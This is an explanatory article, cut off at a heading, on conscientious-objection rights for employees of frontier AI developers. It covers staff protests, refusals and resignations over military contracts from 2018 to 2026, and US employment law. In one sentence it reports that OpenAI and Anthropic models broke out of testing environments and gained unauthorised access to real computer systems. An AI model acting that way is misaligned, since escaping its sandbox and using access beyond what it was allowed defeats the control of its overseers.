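# Conscientious objection rights for employees of frontier AI developers

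## What a right to refuse work would mean at an AI company

A right to refuse is a formal entitlement to decline assigned work on grounds of conscience and keep one's job, pay and standing. An employee who uses it is an objector. The idea is old in the military and medicine, where the law in many countries exempts people who cannot in conscience fight or take part in certain treatments. It is fairly new in the AI industry, where the people asking for it work at frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In May 2026, DeepMind staff in the UK included an individual right to refuse among the demands of their union campaign (Fortune, 2026).

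Anyone can already refuse a task and take the consequences. A right to refuse would bar the employer from responding by dismissing the employee, cutting her pay or holding back her career. A formal right is written down in a company policy, a union agreement or a statute, so it doesn't depend on having a sympathetic manager. It covers only the work assigned to the employee and gives her no say over what her colleagues do or what her company sells.

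The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* describes a common view among philosophers that conscientious objectors want an exemption to preserve their own moral integrity and leave reform to others. It also reports some dissent from this view, because objectors often act openly, and when many object at once the effect can come close to political protest.

The disagreement matters because people may want such a right at an AI company for two different reasons. One is respect for the employee's conscience, which an exemption satisfies even if the project goes ahead without her. The other is AI safety, meaning a lower chance of serious harm from AI through misuse, accident or loss of human control. An exemption improves safety only if it has some effect beyond excusing her from the work.

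### One engineer, six courses of action

Suppose a manager at an American AI company assigns an engineer to adapt the company's language model for a military customer, which will use it to sort intelligence reports and suggest targets. The contract is lawful, but the engineer thinks the work is wrong. She could use a right to refuse, if she had one, or do one of five other things that people often confuse with it.

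| Course of action | What she does | What it costs her | What she wants from her employer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal under a right | Declines this task and stays available for others | On paper nothing; in practice perhaps goodwill | Other work for her |
| Petition | Signs a letter against the contract, and may keep working on it | Usually little, unless managers hold it against her | A new policy for the whole company |
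| Whistleblowing | Reports that the system skips a human check the contract requires | Possibly her job; prosecution if she discloses secrets unlawfully | An end to the wrongdoing |
| Strike | Stops work together with colleagues until the company meets a demand | Her pay while it lasts, and some risk to her job | A concession |
| Resignation | Leaves | Salary, unvested shares and her influence inside | Nothing further |
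| Civil disobedience | Openly breaks a law in protest, for instance by occupying an office | Arrest, and probably her job | A new policy, under public pressure |

A petition is a collective request for a change of policy. In April 2026 hundreds of AI researchers at Google signed one. As Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported, they urged the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to keep the company's AI systems out of classified US defence work. They wanted the company to refuse the work, and signing did not excuse any of them from a task. Petitioners may keep working on a contract while they try to end it. A conscientious objector wants to be taken off the project and need not seek any change to the contract.

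Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing or danger found at work to someone who can act on it. A whistleblower needs information that others lack. Our engineer can object to the contract without any such information, for example if her company announced it in a press release. Conversely, a whistleblower may be willing to do the work once somebody has fixed the fault. The law forbids retaliation for some reports, known as protected disclosures, but whistleblowers have fared badly in practice. *Whistleblowing, ethics of* (Boot, 2022) mentions demotion, bullying, dismissal and even imprisonment.

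A strike is a collective withdrawal of labour to win something from an employer, and it normally ends when the employer concedes enough. One participant in *Stop pushing the bus*, an online forum discussion, argued from this that AI researchers who stop work on making models more capable until safety research catches up aren't really striking. A company can end a pay strike by raising pay, but it can't end this refusal because the researchers are refusing the job itself, so in effect they are asking for a transfer or quitting.

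An individual right to refuse work would not obviously cover employees who refuse together. The DeepMind campaign included plans for "research strikes" in which staff would abstain from work on core products such as the Gemini assistant, according to the Communication Workers Union. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, an online proposal, describes a pledge under which every signer would stop work on advancing models for at least K months if at least N employees at each frontier developer signed. Signers could spend those months on anything else. Nobody would have to stop until enough others had promised to, which would remove the fear of stopping alone.

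Resignation is the only option that needs nobody's permission. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, resigned in October 2026 over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she joined in 2023 and first worked on AI for routing power through the electrical grid. The day after Google announced its classified contract with the Pentagon, she began a private refusal to work, using her own sick leave and holiday.

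A right to refuse military tasks would not have addressed her concerns. She objected to working for a company with military contracts at all, and she had also come to doubt that general-purpose AI would do society any net good.

The most widely accepted account in the Stanford entry defines civil disobedience as a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of law that aims to change laws or government policies. Refusing a manager's instruction doesn't qualify, because it may breach an employment contract but isn't ordinarily a crime. A protest against a company also fits the definition only loosely, or indirectly if it aims to change the policy of a government that is the company's customer. Sit-ins, such as those Google employees held at company offices over cloud contracts with Israel's government, come closer because protesters who stay after the owner tells them to leave may be trespassing.

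Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide*, searched US newspapers for actions by staff at Google and Microsoft up to March 2025 and found 153. The most common were anonymous leaks and whistleblowing to the media (33), quiet internal protests such as petitions (33), and lawsuits (25). Abdalla's catalogue of possible actions lists "refuse to build" as a separate kind of protest, but it is not among the most common kinds found. This is weak evidence that refusals are rare, because leaks to the media usually get reported, while an engineer who persuades her manager to give her a different project will not appear in a newspaper.

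### At-will employment

In the United States, the consequences of refusing work depend heavily on the "at will" rule, which covers most employees. Their employer may dismiss them at any time, for any reason the law does not forbid or for no reason, and they may leave just as freely. Forbidden reasons include race, sex, religion and retaliation for certain kinds of reports. An individual contract or a union agreement can set a stricter standard, such as good cause. Without such an agreement, an engineer who turns down a lawful military project on ethical grounds can usually be fired for it, with exceptions that vary by state and by the nature of her belief. In Britain, employers generally need a fair reason to dismiss someone who has served a qualifying period, although refusing a reasonable instruction can count as a fair reason.

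In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had accused it of putting corporate interests ahead of safety. The company cited a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes the allegation as mishandling sensitive information. If the three worked on ordinary at-will terms, OpenAI did not need to prove that allegation to dismiss them. The true reason would matter in court only if the law forbade firing them for it.

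Still, employees with little legal protection can have bargaining power. Curi also reports that the best AI researchers are so scarce that pay packages for the most elite have reached hundreds of millions of dollars, which gives them enormous leverage over their employers. Such a researcher can probably already decline a project without a written right to do so, because the company would rather give in than lose them. The engineer in the example may not have that protection, so a formal right would change her position far more than an elite researcher's.

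### Objections to use and objections to development

So far the engineer has objected to how a customer will use a model, and the standard examples are weapons and surveillance. She might instead object to how her company develops the model, or to its developing the model at all. For example, her manager might assign her to a training run that she thinks will produce something too dangerous to control, or tell her to end a safety test two weeks early to meet a launch date.

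Someone drafting a right to refuse work would need to distinguish objections to how a model is used from objections to training the next one. An objection to use usually concerns a particular customer and contract, and most of the company's staff work on something else, so the objector can be moved. Reassigning someone who objects to training is harder because training the next model is the company's main business and a large part of the technical staff contributes to it. An objection that a training run is too dangerous also rests partly on a technical prediction, which colleagues with the same values and data may disagree with, while a pacifist's objection to targeting software doesn't depend on a forecast.

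Until 2026, nearly all the well-known episodes in which AI staff opposed their employer's projects were about how the technology would be used. Abdalla's count of 153 actions shows a similar pattern, although many of them were about working conditions, discrimination or harassment. Among the leading causes, only war and Palestine, with 22 actions between them, were about what customers do with the technology, and none was about dangerous development.

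Most arguments about catastrophic risk, however, are about development, though some are about use, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. A model that escapes human control can do damage before the company has sold it. According to PBS, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart in the summer of 2026 that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A clause that let staff decline to work on military contracts would not have applied to those tests.

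In 2026 many objections to development became public. Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that the two companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. Curi reports that several colleagues who stayed at Anthropic endorsed his concerns. By November some researchers at the two companies were saying that all training of new models should stop, according to anonymous interviews by the news site Axios, summarised in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026).

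The largest of these protests was *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published in July and signed by 1,171 employees of frontier developers, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Fortune (2026) later put the number of signers at more than 1,300. The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. The signers neither asked their employers for permission to stop working on automated AI development nor pledged to stop. The prominent protests against development have been letters and resignations, while the best-known refusals of assignments have been about how AI is used. A right to refuse work because of catastrophic risk would therefore have very little precedent.

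### The AI Now recommendation of 2018

The AI Now Institute, a research institute at New York University that studies the social effects of AI, made an early formal statement of the idea in *AI Now Report 2018* (Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues, 2018). The report was written at the end of a year in which Google staff had campaigned against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. In its fifth recommendation, the report calls on technology companies to protect conscientious objectors through clear policies, to recognise employees' right to know what they are helping to build, and to let them decline such work "without retaliation or retribution".

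The right to know is easy to overlook, but without it employees may be unable to use the other two. Large companies divide projects into pieces, so an engineer who improves an image classifier may never learn that it will be used in a drone. The problem is harder with general-purpose models, because a company training one may not know who will use it two years later, or for what. Even if the company told workers on the base model everything it knew, they might still not know what they were contributing to.

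Whittaker and colleagues were plainly thinking of objections to how technology is used, since their conclusion describes the objectors as people who do not want to work on military or policing contracts. They did not say who decides whether an objection counts, who does the work instead, or what an objector can do if the company breaks its promise. The last omission is awkward because they found, elsewhere in the report, that ethical commitments have little measurable effect on how companies develop software unless structures of accountability back them up, and a company policy on refusal is such a commitment.

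### From a right to less harm

The safety case for a right to refuse work holds only if the right makes more people refuse, their refusals change what companies build or sell, and those changes reduce harm. For example, a policy that triples the number of objectors does nothing for safety if managers can replace all of them within a week.

Only refusals that would not have happened without the right count towards the first claim. The engineer might have refused anyway if she is a scarce specialist. If she is not, she may keep quiet despite the policy because she doubts that anyone will honour it when deciding promotions. When she does refuse, her manager gives the task to a colleague and the system reaches the customer on schedule, unless so many people refuse, or people with such rare skills, that the company has to delay or reconsider. Even if the company drops the contract, the military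 may buy from another developer, whose model could be better or worse at telling combatants from civilians.

Reducing harm by refusing work is even harder in AI development. A researcher who refuses to cut a safety test short may gain two more weeks of testing, which reduces harm if the test finds something and the company acts on it. But if a researcher refuses to help train the next model, rivals are still training theirs. *Pacing the Frontier* makes this point about its signers' own employers, saying that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

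## What refusals at AI companies achieved without a legal right, 2018 to 2026

Between 2018 and 2026, staff at Google, Microsoft and OpenAI opposed military and intelligence contracts without any formal right to refuse the work. They signed petitions, occupied offices, resigned and, in one well-documented case, turned down an assignment. Their employers made concessions several times, though usually only in part and sometimes only temporarily.

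### Google's air gap and Project Maven, 2018

In early 2018, nine software engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build a security feature called an air gap. The main account, Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018), relies on four current and former employees who spoke anonymously.

An air gap physically separates a set of computers from every other network. Commercial cloud providers normally keep many customers' data on shared machines, but an air-gapped customer gets its own isolated hardware. Security agencies want this for secret data, and some financial firms want it too. Amazon and Microsoft were already certified to hold classified data. Google wasn't, and without an air gap it might struggle to win parts of JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth more than $10 billion. The engineers objected to helping the government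 wage war, not to the feature itself.

Google's top technical executive, Urs Hölzle, listened to the "Group of Nine" and said the company would postpone the feature, according to one of Bloomberg's sources. Another source said the group had managed to reduce the feature's scope. Bloomberg mentions no punishment, and like-minded colleagues treated the group as heroes.

This is surprising because the feature wasn't technically hard and Google could easily have found other engineers to build it. Replaceability, the degree to which someone else does the refused work anyway, was therefore high. But the nine were influential, and ordering colleagues to build the feature over their objections would have given other engineers a reason to join them. Bloomberg's sources credit the boycott with setting off the much larger protests that followed. Executives may have preferred a delay to a confrontation.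 This is an inference, since Google declined to comment, and the feature may simply not have been urgent.

A formal right to refuse would have covered the nine, since they declined a task assigned to them. It might also have made them less effective, because a company with a routine procedure for objectors could have excused all nine and quietly given the feature to another team.

The larger protests concerned Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme to analyse drone footage. Most staff outside the cloud division learned of Google's contract only in February 2018, five months after the company signed it. *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (Gray, 2018) reported Google's defence that the software flagged images for human review and served only non-offensive purposes. The protesters petitioned Google to cancel the project and adopt a policy that neither it nor its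 contractors would ever build "warfare technology". More than 4,000 people, about 5% of full-time staff, signed the petition, and about a dozen resigned.

In June 2018 Google said that it would not renew the contract, and it published a set of AI principles that ruled out work on weapons and on surveillance that violates international norms. The immediate cost was small. Diane Greene, who ran the cloud division, had told staff that the contract was worth $9 million, though later reports said that Google expected $15 million, growing to as much as $250 million. That October Google withdrew from the bidding for JEDI, a larger contract. It said that the work might conflict with the new principles and that it lacked the certifications for parts of the work. The air-gap refusal may have contributed to the lack of certifications.

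Google's Maven contract expired in March 2019 and Palantir, a data-analysis company with many government customers, took over the work, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. The Pentagon has since made Maven a core military system with multi-year funding. The protest may still have slowed the Pentagon's development of military AI. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026) describes the break with Google as a setback to that development, but gives no estimate of the delay.

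Google also returned to defence work. In December 2022 it won a share of the $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract that replaced JEDI. In February 2025 it removed the pledges on weapons and surveillance from its principles, where they had stood for six years and eight months. A blog post co-written by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, cited global competition for AI leadership. By April 2026 Google was negotiating to supply its Gemini models for air-gapped classified networks, so the nine engineers had at most delayed its entry into that business.

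Organising had also become harder for staff. In an interview for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), Laura Nolan, a former Google employee who had resigned over Maven, said the company responded to the protests by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network.

### Project Nimbus, 2021 to 2024

Google signed the Project Nimbus contract in 2021, while the weapons pledge was in force. Under this $1.2 billion contract, Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government, including its military. Israel's finance ministry said at the time that the terms barred the suppliers from shutting off services in response to a boycott. Withdrawing was therefore harder for Google than it had been with Maven, where it only had to let a contract run out.

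The workers who opposed Nimbus feared Israel would use the technology against Palestinians. After October 2023, they said Israel was doing so in the Gaza war, which Google denied. They organised for three years and, according to their campaign, No Tech for Apartheid, never heard from an executive about their concerns.

On 16 April 2024, Google workers protesting the company's Israeli contract held ten-hour sit-ins at its offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California. Police arrested nine of them, HR Dive reported. Google kept the contract and at first fired 28 people. By the end of the month it had fired about 50 people or put them on administrative leave, according to the complaint described in AP's *Fired Google workers ousted over Israeli contract protests file complaint* (2024). That was about 0.03% of the roughly 180,000 people who worked for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Google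 said it had confirmed that everyone it fired took part in disruption inside its buildings, but the campaigners said some of them had not directly participated.

The dismissed workers took their complaint to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the US agency that hears charges of retaliation against employees who act together. The public docket, NLRB's *Google, LLC* (2024), lists a New York charge of retaliation and discharge filed on the same day, 29 April 2024, which is almost certainly the Nimbus complaint. The case was still open in May 2026, and the docket showed nothing after the original charge, though it does not list every action.

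In an earlier case, the board accused Google of firing five employees for workplace activism. Fortune (2021) reported that the company settled privately with one of them, the engineer Laurence Berland. Neither side disclosed the terms. Even employees with a good legal claim may wait years for an outcome, which may never be made public.

A right to refuse assigned work would probably not have protected the people at the sit-ins. Google said it fired them for disruption, and such a right does not cover occupying an office.

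The following month, about 200 people at Google DeepMind tried a gentler approach and signed a letter asking the company to end its contracts with military organisations. They made up roughly 5% of the division, according to The Verge Today's *Google DeepMind staff call for end to military contracts*. About the same share of Google's whole staff had signed the Maven petition. The DeepMind signatories won no visible concession, and nine months later Google dropped the weapons pledge.

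### Microsoft, 2024 to 2025

Microsoft staff ran a similar campaign, No Azure for Apartheid, named after the company's cloud platform. They wanted Microsoft to stop serving the Israeli military. In October 2024 the company fired two of them after they organised a vigil at its headquarters for Palestinians killed in Gaza. In April 2025 two engineers interrupted its fiftieth-anniversary celebrations. Microsoft fired one and cut short the notice period of the other, who had already resigned. In May it fired another engineer for interrupting a speech by its chief executive, Satya Nadella. That month Microsoft said its reviews had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza.

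In August 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military surveillance agency, was keeping a vast archive of intercepted Palestinian phone calls in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft hired a law firm to investigate. Later that month, protesters occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and the company fired four more employees over protests on its premises. On 25 September, Smith announced that Microsoft had cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, but the company kept the rest of its business with the Israeli military.

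The press reports probably mattered more than the protests. More than a year of campaigning had led only to a review that cleared Microsoft, but the company cut off the services seven weeks after the Guardian published its story. Smith publicly thanked the newspaper and said its sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers. He based the decision on the company's existing rule against using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, so Microsoft did not have to concede that the protesters were right about the contract as a whole.

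Staff may still have been important. The journalists relied partly on leaked Microsoft documents and sources within the company. The protests had already made Microsoft's Israeli contracts a public issue, which probably made the story harder to ignore.

At least eight of Microsoft's about 228,000 employees lost their jobs. It is unclear what they achieved for the people under surveillance, because the Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data off Microsoft's servers within days of the first story and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead.

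### Anthropic's refusal, 2026

In February 2026 the refusal came from a whole company, Anthropic. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The company had relaxed its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

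The Pentagon wanted an any-lawful-use clause, which lets a government customer use an AI model for every purpose the law permits. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the sequence of events from a later court opinion. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, directed his department to put the clause in its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept it, and Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a supply-chain risk. Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The declaration also keeps defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

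Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two separate legal powers to designate it a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in San Francisco held that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing the company for its criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other power. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing functions the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

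Anthropic was in much the same position as an employee who refuses an assignment. It kept its own models out of uses it thought wrong and was blacklisted for doing so. OpenAI signed a Pentagon contract within hours of the blacklisting decision. By May, Nolan reported, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI had also accepted similar terms. The Pentagon lost some time and a supplier it was already using, but it still got powerful models on the terms it wanted.

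The refusal also gave staff at other companies an example to point to when they asked their own employers to hold out. But after the Pentagon punished Anthropic, executives at those companies could say that refusing was dangerous for the business.

### The "We Will Not Be Divided" letter and OpenAI

Employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", in the last week of February 2026. They urged their executives to put aside their differences and keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. The Next Web reported about 800 signers from Google and 100 from OpenAI. A coalition of unions and campaign groups at Google, Amazon and Microsoft, including the organisers of the Nimbus and Azure protests, published a similar letter the same week.

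The letter was meant to stop the customer from turning to another developer when one refused. If every leading developer refused, the customer would have to negotiate or accept a worse model. The plan depended on every company refusing, but OpenAI signed a deal within days.

OpenAI's researchers objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. The chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for having been "opportunistic and sloppy" (Financial Times, *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use*, 2026) and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of the deal. This was a real but limited concession. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan in May that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the government would not use its models for certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance, but he warned that OpenAI had published only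 a small part of it and that other clauses might undermine the guarantee. Since staff and customers complained at the same time, it's hard to say which of them OpenAI was responding to.

### Google's Pentagon contract, 2026

Two months later, on 27 April, more than 580 Google staff, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, sent Pichai a letter opposing classified defence work. A third of them asked to stay anonymous for fear of retaliation. An organiser told the Financial Times that the Maven protest had inspired them and that there was "almost total consensus" within DeepMind against the programme. The signatures alone don't show anything close to that level of agreement, although people who agree with a letter often don't sign it.

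The letter's signers argued that Google could not enforce any limit it negotiated on the military's use of its models, because it could not see how they were being used on an air-gapped network, one cut off from the internet. Quartz (2026) reported that the signers also wanted Google to disclose its existing defence contracts and set up a permanent ethics board that included employees.

Google signed the contract a few hours after the letter became public, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. The contract let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". It included language that the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that this creates no enforceable obligation. Bullock read the contract as even requiring Google to remove technical safeguards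 that stopped the government from doing something lawful. About 1,000 people eventually signed the letter, roughly 0.5% of Alphabet's staff. That was a tenth of the share that had signed the Maven petition. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military.

Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, had spent the previous two months on a different strategy. He thought Google would not care if a hundred ordinary research engineers quit, but could not do without a few people who were very hard to replace. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes settling on one of them, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a public pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. In February Turner organised a petition asking Dean to stop any deal that crossed basic red lines, and about 250 colleagues signed it within two days. He also drafted 25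 pages of contract terms and oversight rules. Hassabis referred the draft to senior policy staff, who had given no assessment by the time Google signed.

Turner argued that a threat to resign works better when it comes from fewer people. If several senior people threaten to leave together, the company can offer a few of them large retention bonuses, and the threat collapses because none of them knows how committed the others are. One person whose departure would badly hurt the company doesn't have this problem. The theory was never really tested. Dean publicly signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, but Turner doubts that he ever threatened to resign over Google's own Pentagon contract. Dean left Google in August 2026, and Turner notes in an addition to *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026) that no public information connects Dean's departure with the deal.

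The campaign may have had some effect on the Pentagon. In March, the New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven after staff protests years earlier. Google researchers' signatures on the court brief had added to their worries. Turner believes his work increased the Pentagon's hesitation, which is plausible because he recruited Dean and several other signers. If there was a delay, it lasted weeks.

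Google did turn down one military project in the same period. In February it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, although its entry had been successful. Google officially cited a lack of resources, but Bloomberg, whose report Turner quotes, saw records of an internal ethics review that took place before the withdrawal. Reviewers can reject a drone swarm because its purpose is clear, but a contract that allows any lawful use doesn't specify a use for them to reject or a task for an individual objector to refuse.

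### The resignations of 2026

Turner left over the contract and published his account in July. At the time, he knew of only one other person who had done the same: René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security. Mayrhofer said that Google's management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*).

More people followed in October, including Sofia Liguori and the DeepMind researcher Andreas Kirsch, who had called himself "incredibly ashamed" in April. The BBC reported their reasons, and Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) reproduces the report at length. Liguori said that Google's growing military work had made her lose faith in its stated values. Kirsch thought Google's oversight of itself was too weak for classified military work and for developing superintelligent AI safely.

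The employees who resigned accepted personal losses and risks. Turner had turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was unemployed when he wrote his essay. Liguori spoke to the BBC despite a contract that restricted her from doing so. The resignations have had no visible effect on the deal. Google told the BBC that it follows a consistent process for reviewing such deals. One DeepMind employee expected that people early in their careers could replace those who left. Other staff turned to collective bargaining, and the union campaign at DeepMind began within weeks of the deal.

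A right to refuse would have helped Turner as little as it would have helped Liguori. Turner did not want to improve a model that Google had agreed to supply without binding limits, but at a company built around one family of models, most technical work improves that model in some way.

### When staff prevailed

| Episode | Who acted | Tactic | Cost to them | Employer's response | Did the result last? |
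| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google air gap, 2018 | 9 engineers | Refused the task | None reported | Postponed the feature or reduced its scope | No; Google was negotiating air-gapped work by 2026 |
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | Over 4,000, about 5% of staff | Petition; about a dozen resignations | Jobs of those who resigned | Let the contract expire and renounced weapons work | Until February 2025; Palantir took over the work |
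| Google, Project Nimbus, 2021–24 | About 50 punished, 0.03% of staff | Campaign, then sit-ins | Dismissal or leave; nine arrests | Kept the contract | No concession |
| DeepMind letter, 2024 | About 200, 5% of the division | Letter | None reported | No visible change | No concession |
| Microsoft, 2024–25 | At least 8 dismissed, under 0.01% of staff | Disrupted events, sit-ins | Dismissal | Cut some services to one unit after press reports | The unit reportedly planned to use Amazon |
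| OpenAI, 2026 | About 100 signed the February letter | Letter, internal criticism, at least one senior resignation | Job of the person who resigned | Apologised and promised to renegotiate | Unclear; most of the contract is secret |
| Google Pentagon contract, 2026 | About 600, later 1,000, or 0.3% to 0.5% of staff | Letters; several resignations | Jobs of those who resigned | Signed within hours | No concession |
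| Anthropic, 2026 | The company itself | Refused the Pentagon's terms | Exclusion from Pentagon work | Not applicable | Still refusing in September; rivals accepted the terms |

Staff won concessions in four of these cases, none of which required the company to give up much. Google postponed a feature it had not yet built and let a small contract expire. Microsoft cut off one unit and kept the rest of its Israeli business. OpenAI kept its Pentagon contract and promised to change parts of it. Nimbus, by contrast, was worth far more than Google's initial Maven contract, and its terms made withdrawal difficult. The 2026 contract gave Google access to a market for classified AI worth tens of billions of dollars.

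Outside pressure also helped. Maven, Microsoft's storage of intercepted calls and OpenAI's contract all became public controversies, and OpenAI lost customers. Google's 2026 contract attracted less attention. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that some colleagues had not heard of the letter against it, and suspected that people had moved on after the row over OpenAI. The air-gap refusal is the exception, since it was over before the press found out. Publicity alone was not enough, since the Nimbus sit-ins were widely reported but failed.

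The customer's ability to punish a refusal probably also mattered. Defence officials harshly criticised Google for leaving Maven but did not exclude its products from their systems. After what happened to Anthropic, Google's executives had reason to expect worse than criticism.

The share of staff who took part explains less. About 5% was enough to end Google's work on Maven, but the same share of DeepMind staff failed in 2024, and Microsoft changed course with far fewer people openly protesting. A small group can matter if it has information or skills that the company can't easily do without. Protests by larger groups can still fail if management expects staff to sign a letter and go back to work.

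Laura Nolan attributes the difference between 2018 and 2026 to the job market. She said that layoffs have weakened tech workers and that their employers think AI may replace some of them. Her explanation fits ordinary engineers better than elite researchers, who are scarce. If those researchers had refused to work on Gemini in April 2026, Google might have behaved differently. Most of the senior people who opposed the deal signed something, but few are known to have threatened to stop work.

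These cases can't show which explanation is right. Between 2018 and 2026 the contracts became more valuable, engineers' job prospects worsened, Google closed its internal forums, the Pentagon began to punish refusal and competitors accepted its terms. Each of these changes would be expected to weaken staff influence, and there are too few episodes to separate their effects. The causes of the Maven decision are also hard to separate, because the refusal by the nine engineers, the petition, the resignations and the press coverage all came within a few months. Google might have dropped the contract even if one of them had not happened.

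Only the air-gap case involved employees refusing a specific assignment, which is what a formal right would protect. It is encouraging because nine people delayed a feature that others could have built, apparently without being punished. But it is one case, known from anonymous sources, at a company that was unusually tolerant of dissent at the time.

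## Finding out which refusals the law already protects

Suppose a researcher refuses the assignment from the earlier example, to adapt a language model so that a military customer can sort intelligence reports and pick targets. The military contract is lawful, she has no union agreement, and her employment contract doesn't mention conscience. If she works in California, her employer can probably dismiss her unless her objection is religious. In London she would have an arguable claim but no general right to be reassigned. Her chances of keeping the job are best in Munich, because German courts require employers to take an employee's conscience into account when they assign work.

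### United States: the public-policy exception

Most US states make an exception to at-will employment for dismissals that violate public policy. The clearest case is an employee fired for refusing to commit a crime. In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp.* (1980), the Supreme Court of New Jersey considered whether the exception also covers a scientist who objects to lawful research on ethical grounds.

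Grace Pierce, a doctor, directed research on therapeutic drugs at Ortho. In 1975 her team was developing loperamide, a liquid treatment for diarrhoea in infants, children and elderly people. The formula contained saccharin, which some scientists then suspected of causing cancer. The team agreed that the formula was unsuitable for the United States, and developing a version with less saccharin might have taken about three months. Then the team changed its mind, apparently on instructions from the marketing division. Only Pierce still objected, saying that the work would violate her understanding of the Hippocratic oath. Her supervisor took her off the project and asked her to choose another. Her salary would have stayed the same, but she believed the company was demoting her, so she resigned and sued for damages.

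The court assumed in Pierce's favour that she had lost her job because of the dispute, but still ruled against her without a trial. It held that an employer may not dismiss someone for declining an act that would violate "a clear mandate of public policy". That mandate can come from legislation, regulations, court decisions and sometimes a professional code of ethics, but not from the employee's personal morals. The Hippocratic oath's general language did not forbid laboratory research, and Ortho could not test the drug on people without federal approval. Pierce had also called saccharin controversial rather than harmful, so the judges saw only a difference of medical opinion.

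The majority warned of "chaos" if a single doctor's conscience could determine whether a project continued. This is a good argument against giving employees a veto but a weak one against excusing them, since Ortho had already taken Pierce off the project and was continuing without her. The court also rejected the claim to be excused, holding that nobody has a right to continued employment after refusing research on purely personal moral grounds.

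Justice Pashman, dissenting, accepted the rule but thought Pierce deserved a trial. He cited four sets of guidelines, including the Nuremberg Code and the Declaration of Helsinki, that tell doctors to stay out of experiments with unreasonable risks. An AI researcher would have less to cite, because AI research has no licensing body that enforces a code of ethics. Computing societies publish voluntary codes, but a court could easily decide that their general advice to avoid harm is no clearer than the Hippocratic oath.

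Two earlier cases that the Supreme Court of New Jersey discussed show which refusals the law protects. An X-ray technician who said she lost her job for refusing to perform catheterisations could sue, because the law barred technicians from performing them. A Colorado nurse who refused to cut her staff's overtime because she feared for patients' safety could not sue. A case reaches the jury only if the employee can identify a policy that counts as a clear mandate. Under the model jury instructions from the New Jersey Courts, the judge tells the jury which policy that is, and the jury decides whether the employer fired the plaintiff for a reason related to it.

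*Pierce* binds only New Jersey, but California, where most frontier developers have their headquarters, gives employees no more protection. Its courts require a fired employee to base her claim on a policy found in a constitution, statute or regulation, and a state whistleblower law protects employees who refuse to break the law. Our researcher's assignment is lawful, so neither rule helps her and she loses her job. The result could change if her manager told her to remove a human check that a statute required. Even then, she would normally sue for money rather than to get her job back.

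### United States: religious objections

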